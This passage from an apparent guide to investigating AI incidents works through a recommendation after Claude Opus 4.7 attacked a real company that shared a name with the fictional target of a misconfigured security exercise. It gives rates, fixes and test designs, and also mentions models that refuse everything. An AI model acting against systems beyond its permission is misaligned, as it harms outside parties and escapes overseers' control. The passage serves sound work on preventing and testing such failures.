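Finally, the developer has to check whether the correction has broken anything. A model that refuses everything would pass all of these safety tests. Testers should therefore include ordinary tasks, especially legitimate ones that resemble the failure, such as running an authorised security test or publishing a harmless software package. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of such tasks and the developer will accept a drop of at most 5 percentage points. Ruling out a larger drop takes about 800 runs of each version, at the same power and a one-sided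 5 percent significance level.

### A worked recommendation

The four attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 are a good example because investigators know a fair amount about them, but not everything. A recommendation to the developer could read as follows. The numbers in the tests are suggestions.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | In four runs of a security exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. A configuration error had connected the exercise to the internet, and the instructions did not state which systems were in scope. |
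| Confidence | Very high that the attacks needed the open connection. Moderate that clear limits would have prevented most of them, because a notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the company from 69 to 23 percent in replays of one transcript. Low on why the model assumed that it had permission. |
| Immediate change | Before each run, a program tries to reach outside addresses from inside the exercise and cancels the run if it succeeds. The instructions list every permitted system, the software repeats the list at each step, and the model has a working command to stop. |
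| Later change | Train future models on tasks that they can complete only by exceeding their permission, and reward them for stopping. |
| Test of isolation | Misconfigure 300 exercises on purpose. The program must cancel all of them. |
| Test of behaviour | Run the old and new instructions 150 times each in simulated exercises, three times in each of 50 held-out scenarios. Harmful actions must fall significantly, and success on legitimate tasks must not drop by more than 5 points. |
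| Reopen the case if | Any run reaches an outside address, a model acts against an unlisted system despite the new instructions, or new evidence explains why Opus 4.7 assumed permission. Repeat the behaviour test whenever the model or its scaffolding changes. |

If the program catches all 300 misconfigured exercises, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of similar errors. For the behaviour test, Opus 4.7's rate of 22 percent in Anthropic's simulated exercise is a reasonable starting point. Detecting a fall from 22 to 5 percent takes about 60 independent runs per version. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, 150 runs provide about as much information as 75 independent runs, slightly more than the 60 needed.

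The behaviour test leaves out the network check to show what the model does when isolation fails. If the new instructions don't lower the rate, the developer can keep running exercises behind the network check, but should not give the model open internet access for similar work until another correction has passed.
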